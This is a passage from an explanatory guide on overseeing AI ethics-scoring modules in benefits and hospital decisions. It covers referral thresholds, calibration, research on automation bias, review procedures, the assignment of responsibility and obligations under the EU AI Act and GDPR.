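| 20 times as much | 4.8% |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% |

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every real problem in the cases they see. If they catch only half, a referral prevents half as much harm, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%. Poor review therefore lets more problems through in two ways, because reviewers miss problems in the cases they see and fewer cases are worth sending to them.

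The figure of 20 is a value judgment that no formula can supply, because it weighs ten minutes of a caseworker's time against weeks in which a claimant cannot pay her rent. The people who approved the ethical standard should approve this figure too. A budget manager should not set it alone, because the agency pays for the reviews while claimants suffer most of the harm from misses.

Financial interests have distorted clinical alerts before. *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories* (Baird, Kibbe and Lesandrini, 2020) describes how Practice Fusion, an American supplier of patient-record software, agreed to a $145 million settlement over soliciting nearly $1 million from a drug company to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more opioids than patients needed. A small change to a threshold would be much harder to notice than a new alert, so the deployer should record every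 change, along with the reason for it and the name of the person responsible.

### Why a score is not a probability

A score of 0.45 and a threshold of 4.8% measure different things, so they cannot be compared. In the benefits rubric, 0.45 meant that the case had earned 9 points out of 20. METHAD's 0.2 measures how strongly it recommends a treatment. Neither number is the share of similar cases in which an ethics panel would find a problem, and subtracting the score from 1 does not give that share either.

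The deployer has to measure it. A panel labels a sample of ordinary cases, staff group them by score, and someone counts the problems in each group. Here is an invented sample of 2,000 proposed stoppages:

| Score | Cases | Real problems | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.4 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Over 0.85 | 1,240 | 3 | 0.2% |

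The last column gives calibrated probabilities, at least for cases like those in the sample. Under the 4.8% rule, the agency should refer every case scoring under 0.7. Even for the lowest-scoring cases, the probability of error is far below the 80% at which automatic blocking became worthwhile, so a caseworker should see those as well. An agency that had treated a score of 0.2 as "80% likely to be wrong" would have blocked many correct decisions.

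These figures are rough because the counts are small. With 14 problems in 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 11%, so the agency can't be certain that the second group belongs above the threshold. Different kinds of case may also need separate tables, because a score of 0.6 could be safe for missed assessments but risky for changes of address.

The sample must contain problems at the rate they occur in daily work. The balanced test set in the previous section would make every score look far more alarming than it is in practice.

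### A month's caseload

In another invented example, an agency proposes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 200 (2%) have a real problem. The module refers 90% of the problem cases (its sensitivity) and lets through 90% of the sound ones (its specificity).

The module refers 180 of the 200 problem cases and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only 15.5% of its 1,160 referrals are real problems. It misses the other 20 problem cases. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 193 hours a month. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and problem cases, 90% of its referrals would have been real problems, so a manager who had seen only the test results might expect the reviewers' job to be much easier.

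The module is still useful. If caseworkers spent the same 193 hours on 1,160 cases chosen at random, they would see about 23 problems instead of 180. Checking all 10,000 cases would take 1,667 hours.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Referrals | Real problems among them | Problems missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 1,160 | 15.5% | 20 | 193 hours |
| 90% and 95% | 670 | 26.9% | 20 | 112 hours |
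| 95% and 80% | 2,150 | 8.8% | 10 | 358 hours |

The results in the second row would require a better module. The third row shows what might happen if the agency kept the same module and widened the referral band. It would catch ten more problems but add 980 needless reviews. Under the agreed ratio, catching ten more problems justifies at most 200 needless reviews, so the wider band would not be worth it.

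These figures count the problems that reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the 180, they miss 54. The agency then misses 74 problems in total, most of them in files that a reviewer has seen. Improving the reviewers' work could then prevent more harm than improving the module. Because 84.5% of referrals contain no problem, a reviewer also has little reason to expect one in any particular file, and she would usually be correct even if she dismissed it unread.

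### What happens when people oversee algorithms

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He thinks an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show that its proposed oversight works, before relying on a person to catch mistakes. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his point that overseers often have little time and many cases to review.

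A large European experiment supports part of his argument. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants performed. Some worked alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

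The professionals followed both AIs equally often. They somewhat favoured women when working alone, but not when using the fair AI. With the generic AI they discriminated against women, so neither the warning nor the human overseer removed the bias. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

But the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The AI's influence was weak, but evidently enough to pass on the discrimination. The experiment shows that an agency can have frequent overrides and still get biased results, though it does not show that human oversight is useless in general.

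Doctors took more notice of a well-tested medical calculator. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British GPs to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 invented patients. After each estimate, the GPs saw the figure from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could change their answer. The researchers measured the calculator's influence as a "weight of advice":

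weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − calculator's estimate)

A GP who moves her estimate from 10% to 20% after seeing a calculator figure of 30% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the calculator, and 1 would mean she had adopted its figure.

The average was 0.54, but the GPs ended up near the middle in only 12% of responses. They ignored the calculator in 29.0% and adopted its figure completely in 27.2%. They moved less when they were surer of their first estimate. Half of them had read how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no significant difference to how far they moved.

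A high weight may be a good thing for QCancer, because the calculator has a record of telling cancer patients from others. It would be harder to justify for an ethics-scoring module, which has no such record. Managers should also be wary of averages, because a team with an average weight of 0.5 might consist of people who always follow the module and people who never do.

Court research is similarly mixed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges in one study followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while participants in a laboratory experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Some judges did better than the algorithm they overrode. A model with additional information predicted those judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately, which suggests that the better judges were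 using facts the algorithm lacked. Overrides of an ethics-scoring module are therefore most valuable when they rest on something missing from its input, such as the daughter's flight.

Advice can also make capable people perform worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice. A deployer that measures its reviewers only in the first month may therefore get a misleading result.

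All this evidence concerns scores that predict facts or performance, and much of it comes from artificial settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) says that researchers have studied the moral side of oversight far less than its technical and organisational sides. A caseworker who lets a stoppage through may never find out whether she was right, whereas someone reviewing a cancer estimate can eventually learn whether the patient had cancer.

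### How people respond to moral advice

Experiments on chatbots come closer to an ethics-scoring module because the advice concerns right and wrong. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for doing so and sometimes against. The researchers then showed each of their American participants one of these answers before asking them to judge either the diverting or the pushing version of the trolley problem.

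The advice influenced people's judgments in both versions and reversed the majority view in the pushing version. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, and these supposedly independent judgments also varied with the advice they had read. Reviewers' own assurances are therefore poor evidence that they judge independently.

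The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it leaves out the least attentive readers, who may behave differently. The study also used runaway-trolley dilemmas, which are unlike the decisions most caseworkers face. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two further studies with 1,925 participants and found that ChatGPT's advice had effects similar to an expert's on many decisions but not all. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI. The same might be true of junior caseworkers who worry about blame.

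A chatbot that always gave the same answer would still influence people, all in the same direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* warns that any moral leaning in ChatGPT could affect the morality of a whole society, citing about a billion user messages a day.

The best evidence on ordinary dilemmas is *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). Its three studies covered choices between one's own interests and other people's. In the first, participants trusted human advisers more than a language model but found the model's advice equally persuasive. In the second, participants used a real language model that the researchers had set up to perform well or badly beforehand, and its earlier performance did not affect how persuasive its advice was. In the third, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with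 none, though absurd reasons may have made recommendations less persuasive.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough. This weakens two common safeguards. Warning a caseworker that the module has made mistakes before may not make her more careful with its current advice, and giving her sensible reasons for that advice may not make her think harder about the case.

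People also rate AI moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans when they did not know the source. Landes and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which people rated a language model's moral advice more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's.

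Most raters in this research have no training in ethics, so *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) included a small expert panel of academics and clergy as well as business students. The study compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. GPT-4 had an example of his writing to imitate. Participants found the two about equally useful and chose GPT-4's advice in 57% of direct comparisons. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to show a real preference.

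In the main experiment of 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. After reading both answers, 53.2% of those who knew the sources preferred the human's answer, compared with 46.3% of those who did not. Staff who object to an ethics-scoring module in a meeting may therefore come to rely on it after a few weeks of reading its output. High ratings show that advice is convincing, but not that it leads to better decisions, and convincing advice is harder to question when it is wrong.

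### Four review procedures

Deployers can influence how much people rely on the module. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, comes partly from motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls. The table compares four procedures for the agency with 1,160 referrals a month. The extra minutes in the table are assumptions.

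| Procedure | Problem it addresses | Extra time a month |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | The score shapes the reviewer's first impression | 39 hours, at two minutes a case |
| Giving reasons for agreement and departure | Agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing | 19 hours, at one minute a case |
| A second reader for every case the first one clears | One person overlooks a problem | About 172 hours |
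| Protected time | Reviewers hurry | None beyond the original 193 hours, but the agency cannot use those hours for other work |

Judging first means the caseworker reads the file and records a provisional decision before the screen shows the score. The main argument for it comes from Krügel and colleagues, whose participants read the advice first and could not tell afterwards how much it had affected them. Recording a first judgment makes any change visible but does not prevent it. Pálfi and colleagues had every GP judge first, and the GPs still adopted the calculator's figure in more than a quarter of responses. That study had no group that saw the calculator first, so it cannot show whether the order helped.

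When the module is used as an alarm, the caseworker also knows its verdict before she reviews a case, because it has flagged every case in her queue. The agency can hide the verdict by mixing in some cases that the module approved. Reviewing one approved case for every ten referrals would add 116 cases and take another 19 hours.

Many systems require an explanation only when the user departs from the recommendation, which makes agreement the quickest way to clear a queue. Requiring a reason in both cases removes that incentive. Reasons for departures still matter because Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The experiments above did not test such a rule, and people can write a plausible reason even when they have simply followed the score. The agency should therefore ask for a specific fact, such as "hospital letter covers 3 to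 9 May", and reject entries like "agree with assessment".

A second reader can find problems the first one missed. If the first reader catches 126 of the 180 problems and clears the other 54 along with the 980 sound cases, the second has 1,034 files to read. At the same 70% success rate, she finds about 38 more problems in 172 hours, or one every four and a half hours. Under the agreed ratio, a missed problem counts as much as 20 reviews, or about 3.3 hours of work, so a second reading of everything takes too long to be worthwhile. It is worthwhile for cases scoring under 0.4, where problems are more common and each additional one takes only about two hours to find.

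That estimate is generous because it assumes the readers make unrelated mistakes. Two people who see the same score may make the same mistake, so the second reader should see neither the score nor the first decision until she has recorded her own decision. Colleagues can also share other habits. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A second reader from an independent advice service might notice problems that two caseworkers from the same office accept as normal.

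Protected time is the simplest of the four measures and the easiest to lose. If the agency has 1,160 referrals but provides only 130 hours, each case gets under seven minutes, whatever the procedure requires. Green's remark about schedules supports protecting time, but it is an observation, not a measured effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm a caseworker's career under a productivity target, since a caseworker who stops to telephone a claimant will clear fewer files that day. The agency also needs a rule for busy weeks that payments continue until someone has time to review a proposed stoppage. A ventilator case can't wait, so a hospital needs a second consultant on call.

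If money is limited, an agency should first make sure reviewers have enough time, then have them record a first judgment and a short reason. It can keep second readers for the lowest scores. Reviewers also need written guidance on when to depart from the module, as the professionals in the European study requested. Good reasons to depart from it include a fact missing from the module's input, a mistake in the file, and a standard that doesn't fit the case.

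### What the reviewer's screen should show

The order of the screen matters as much as its content. A caseworker should first see the proposed action, when it will take effect, the relevant documents, and any information that is missing. She then records her provisional decision. Only after that should the screen show:

- the verdict, and how often similar scores have meant a real problem, such as "about 7 in 100"
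- the main considerations on each side, each with a link to the line in the file that supports it
- any split in the panel's labels or between the models
- what the module does not consider, such as the needs of other claimants
- buttons of equal size for following the verdict, departing from it and asking for help

A caseworker learns more from "about 7 in 100" than from 0.45, although it can also encourage her to dismiss the case. The link to the file lets her check a reason rather than just judge whether it sounds plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest asking a chatbot for alternative arguments, and a module could do this automatically by showing the strongest argument against its own verdict.

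None of these features guarantees better judgment. The professionals in the European experiment saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender and nationality, and the discriminatory grades still influenced them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it was also difficult to give meaningful help to people judging the output of an AI that is usually right. A deployer should test the screen with its own staff on files where the module is known to be wrong, and count how many errors they catch.

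### Signs of rubber-stamping

A reviewer who approves whatever the system puts in front of her is rubber-stamping. With an alarm there are two ways to do it, because she can obey every flag or dismiss every flag and let the host system's proposal stand. Baird and colleagues recommend recording who receives clinical alerts, whether they follow them and what happens to the patient. They offer this as advice and report no test of it, but the same records would reveal several warning signs:

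- She upholds far fewer flags than the caseload should contain. Among 200 typical referrals, about 31 should be real problems, so upholding only four needs an explanation.
- She decides in less time than it takes to open the documents.
- Her reasons repeat the module's wording or are the same from case to case.
- Her final decision matches the module almost every time her first judgment differed from it.
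- She misses test cases that contain an obvious error.
- Her decisions become quicker and more uniform as the queue grows.

If reviewers enter their first judgment on the module's scale, managers can also use Pálfi and colleagues' formula to calculate each reviewer's weight of advice. A weight close to 1 in nearly every case suggests that the reviewer is copying the score, and a weight close to 0 suggests that she is ignoring it.

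A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are accepting the module's verdicts without checking them. A good module and a good caseworker should often agree, and a target for disagreement would encourage reviewers to override sound verdicts. Test cases give stronger evidence because the agency knows the right answer. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 test files in which a payment is due to stop because of a missed assessment, but a hospital letter plainly explains the absence. If she lets 12 of the stoppages through, that matters more than her agreement rate. Test files should look like ordinary ones, staff should know that the agency uses them, and no real payment should depend on the result.

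Managers should also check the cases where reviewers override the module, because a reviewer who does so mainly for claimants who resemble her is introducing her own bias. When several reviewers show the same signs at once, the most likely cause is the workload, and the agency should reduce referrals or add staff before disciplining anyone.

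## Assigning responsibility and giving people a way to challenge a verdict

When a reviewer lets a wrong decision through, her name goes on the file, even though other people chose the module, set its thresholds and decided how many cases she would see that day. The deployer needs to divide responsibility among everyone involved before the module is used on live cases. It also has to make sure that a person harmed by an error doesn't have to work out who caused it.

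### One wrong stoppage and the four parties behind it

Suppose the case of the woman who missed two assessments had gone differently. The hospital confirmed her stay in a letter, which the agency scanned into her file. But the integrator, the company that connected the module to the agency's case-management system, had set it up to send typed notes without attachments. The module received a note reading "see attached letter" without the letter, so it found no good reason for her absence. Under the rubric described earlier, the 7-point penalty no longer applied and the score rose from 0.45 to 0.80, above the agency's 0.7 threshold for letting a stoppage through. A caseworker signs these approvals in a batch of 60 each morning, with about a minute for each. She signed this one, and the woman went without her benefit for six weeks.

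| Party | What it controlled | Its part in the error | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the module handles missing information | The module ignored a reference to a letter it did not have | Faults in the module, and weaknesses it knew about but did not disclose |
| Integrator | Which parts of the file reach the module | It left out attachments | Showing that the module receives everything it needs |
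| Deployer (the agency) | Whether to use the module, the thresholds and the staffing | It let payments stop after a one-minute check | The decision itself, and putting it right |
| Reviewer | Whether to sign | She signed without opening the letter | Careful work in the time she has, and reporting when she has too little |

Any of the four could have prevented the error, but some much more easily than others. The integrator could have protected every claimant by changing one setting, while the caseworker would have had to open 60 files a day to look for a problem that nothing on her screen indicated. The integrator and the agency should therefore bear most of the responsibility. The supplier shares some of it, because a module that passed the missing-information test described earlier would probably have requested the letter. The agency should have repeated that test through the live connection,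 since files uploaded by hand would not reveal the fault. If the module runs on a commercial language model, the model's developer is a fifth party and should answer for changing the model without notice.

The claimant should not have to deal with any of this. The agency stopped her money, so it should repay her and then recover what it can from the other companies. Its contracts need to settle that in advance, including who pays to find other claimants affected by the same fault.

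### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can always be shared out like this. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it or predict what it will do. If a machine learns its own rules, neither its maker nor its user can fully control or predict it, so blaming them is unfair, but there is nobody else to blame.

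A good example of such a gap would be a language-model scorer that passed every test and then misread one unusual phrase in a way nobody could have foreseen. The missing letter is a weaker example, because ordinary care would have prevented the error. Deborah Johnson replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people create or avoid such gaps through the arrangements they make. An agency that cannot predict a module's verdicts can decline to use it, or use it only if someone answers for the results.

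It also helps to separate blame from the duty to repair. Even if nobody was careless, the agency still owes the woman six weeks' money, and it can accept that duty without admitting fault. This doesn't fully resolve Matthias's problem, because the woman may want someone to have done wrong, and sometimes nobody has. The agency can still owe her an account of what happened.

When an automated system fails, organisations usually find someone to blame, but Madeleine Clare Elish worries that they blame the wrong person. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots suddenly had to fly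 by hand at high altitude, which they had had little practice doing because of automation, and they received much of the blame.

The caseworker is in a similar position, since an inquiry would find her signature on the stoppage. Signing is her job, and a reviewer who answers for nothing has little reason to be careful, so it is reasonable to blame her if she ignores a letter that is open in front of her. Blaming her is much harder to justify if she has a minute per file. A fair rule is to hold reviewers responsible only in proportion to their information, time and authority, and to hold managers responsible for supplying all three. Managers should also record the length of the queue, so that anyone investigating her decision knows about the other 59 files.

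### When the EU AI Act applies

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so the provider is usually the supplier. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act has no separate role for an integrator, and CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles defined in the law.

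Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include deciding on behalf of a public authority whether to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The agency's case-management system therefore counts as high-risk if it is an AI system. The module itself may also count, because it helps decide whether a benefit stops. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome, but a supplier would find it hard to claim this exemption for a module whose approval lets a payment stop.

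The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates their personal circumstances or behaviour. The module's rubric includes whether the claimant's other income covers rent and food, which looks very much like an evaluation of her finances, although the supplier could argue that the module evaluates the agency's proposal and not the claimant. A supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before launch. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification and the recent amendments.

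The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a whole type and model of system, so a supplier that puts one copy of its module into service in November 2027 could go on supplying the same design to other agencies under the exemption. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change, so agencies should ask for the supplier's position in writing.

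### What the Act would require

**Component suppliers (Article 25).** A module that is not itself high-risk may still be a component of a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of the high-risk system and the component's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For an ethics-scoring module, the agreement should cover test results, known failures and notice of changes. The Omnibus added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model, so a free, open-source module may come without this help.

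A deployer also becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that buys a module for staff training and then uses it to approve stoppages would be changing its purpose. The original supplier must then provide documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. An agency should check a general chatbot's terms for such a clause before building a module on it.

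Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that others can trace how they have worked. The Act lists what the logs of biometric identification systems must contain, but is less specific about logs for a benefits system. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override their output (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 14 Human Oversight*). *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft article for putting little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. An agency should set these out in a job description, because overseers may otherwise not learn them until something has gone wrong.

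**Deployers (Article 26).** The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, in its wording of May 2026, requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep logs for at least six months, tell claimants that it uses the system, and suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act. The caseworker with 60 files can base her best legal argument for more time on the word "support", although the article sets no minimum time per case.

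**Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27).** Before first using a system, a public body must describe how it will use it, who could be harmed and how, what human oversight it will provide, and what it will do if harm occurs. The last item includes complaint mechanisms, according to the May 2026 wording of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, so an agency should design its appeal procedure before launch. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum and that national authorities may therefore demand a more rigorous assessment.

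Article 86 of the EU AI Act (published by the AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to a clear explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc published a commentary arguing that this last limit, together with the restriction to high-risk systems, may leave the right with little practical effect.

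The starting date of Article 86 is also unclear. Before the Omnibus, the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the date for the part of the Act that contains Article 86, but the rule that makes a system high-risk now applies only from December 2027. A claimant who asks for an explanation before then may be told that the system is not yet legally high-risk. An agency can avoid this dispute by explaining its decisions anyway.

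### When a score is already a decision

Data-protection law already applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision even if another organisation makes the final choice.

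A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, she could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had decided nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

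The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that people therefore do not have to invoke it. But the ruling did not make every score unlawful. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, it left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for lawful automated decisions.

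The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to an ethics score. In the invented caseload from the previous section, the module refers 1,160 of 10,000 proposals a month to caseworkers, who depart from its verdict in most of them, so the score does not determine the result. The other 8,840 go ahead because the module did not flag them. If one of these stops a benefit, the decision is almost certainly automated. Signing off such decisions in batches is unlikely to change that, because European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to do more than make a token gesture. An agency that checks only its referred cases for compliance with Article 22 will therefore miss the cases where it is most likely to apply.

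An agency can comply with the law either by having a caseworker make a real decision on every stoppage, using the score as one consideration, or by relying on legislation that authorises automated stoppages and protects claimants' rights. A disability-benefit file also contains health data, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", but an agency can measure how often final decisions follow the verdict, and whether caseworkers who have not seen the score decide the same cases differently.

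In the ventilator case, the score would count as a decision only if the consultant and her colleagues followed it almost automatically. The same software could therefore be lawful in one ward and unlawful in another, depending on how the staff use it.

### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations of automated decisions in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret,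 it has to give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The benefits rubric suits this kind of explanation. The agency could write: "The system rated the proposal to stop your benefit at 0.80. It did not receive your hospital letter. With the letter, the rating would have been 0.45 and a caseworker would have phoned you." A claimant can act on that, but she would learn very little from a copy of the prompt or METHAD's 54 weights. If the scorer is a language model, the agency should run the case with the changed facts before stating what the rating would have been.

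*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a good test of any draft letter. A sentence such as "our system considered all relevant circumstances" fails it because the reader cannot tell what to dispute.

The AI Omnibus did not change the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, in a separate bill. The new wording would make it easier for organisations to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, which matters more to lenders than to benefits agencies. The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows fully automated decisions on more grounds if the organisation tells people about them, considers what they have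 to say and lets them ask for human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions based on health data, so a disability-benefits agency gains less freedom than most organisations.

### Canada's levels and the UK's public records

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. It could therefore cover an ethics-scoring module whether or not the score itself counts as a decision. Departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch and publish the result. Their answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the system needs.

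| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effect of decisions | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person |

Requirements for explanation and expert review also rise with the level, and departments must tell people how to challenge a decision. The levels are clearer than the AI Act's test of "materially influencing" an outcome, but a department can lower its level by earning points for risk-reduction measures. If it earns at least 80% of the available points, its risk score is cut by 15%. Better paperwork could therefore move a benefits system that starts at 56%, in Level III, down to Level II, where no caseworker has to make the final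 decision. An agency copying the method should base the requirement for human review on the possible harm to a claimant, before applying any deduction.

The UK relies more on public disclosure. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record describes what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how people review its output and how someone can appeal. A claimants' group could use the record to learn that an ethics-scoring module exists and ask why attachments do not reach it. But because the record describes the tool as a whole, it would not show the woman's score, nor would it give her any new right to have the decision changed.

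### When hospital software is a medical device

A hospital must first determine whether the module is a medical device, because a medical device needs regulatory clearance before staff use it on patients. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, this depends mainly on the purpose the manufacturer states. Software counts if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment of an individual patient, even if it has no physical contact with the patient. In the Snitem case (C-329/16), the Court of Justice held in 2017 that software which checks prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device.

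No regulator is known to have ruled on an ethics-scoring module, so a module's status depends on what it does. A module that only checks whether staff have recorded consent and consulted the directive looks administrative. METHAD is a harder case because it recommends for or against a treatment. A consultant would use that recommendation to decide about treatment, so a wrong score could harm a patient. This is true even if METHAD's makers argue that the recommendation is ethical and that a doctor has already made the medical judgments.

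If the module is a medical device and informs decisions about treatment, it is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm, as a decision about a ventilator could. An outside body must assess products in all three classes, which makes the AI part high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission proposed changes to the device rules in December 2025, so a supplier should confirm the class before applying.

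In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on it. A rubric that links to each supporting fact is more likely to meet this condition than a score of 0.2 with no explanation.

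A patient may have fewer rights under the AI Act than a benefits claimant, because several of the Act's duties apply only to the uses listed in Annex III.

| AI Act duty | Benefits module (Annex III) | Hospital module that is high-risk only as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Logs and human oversight | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission limits them because device rules give equal protection |
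| Fundamental-rights assessment | Yes, for public bodies | No |
| Telling people about the system | Yes | No |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Yes | No |

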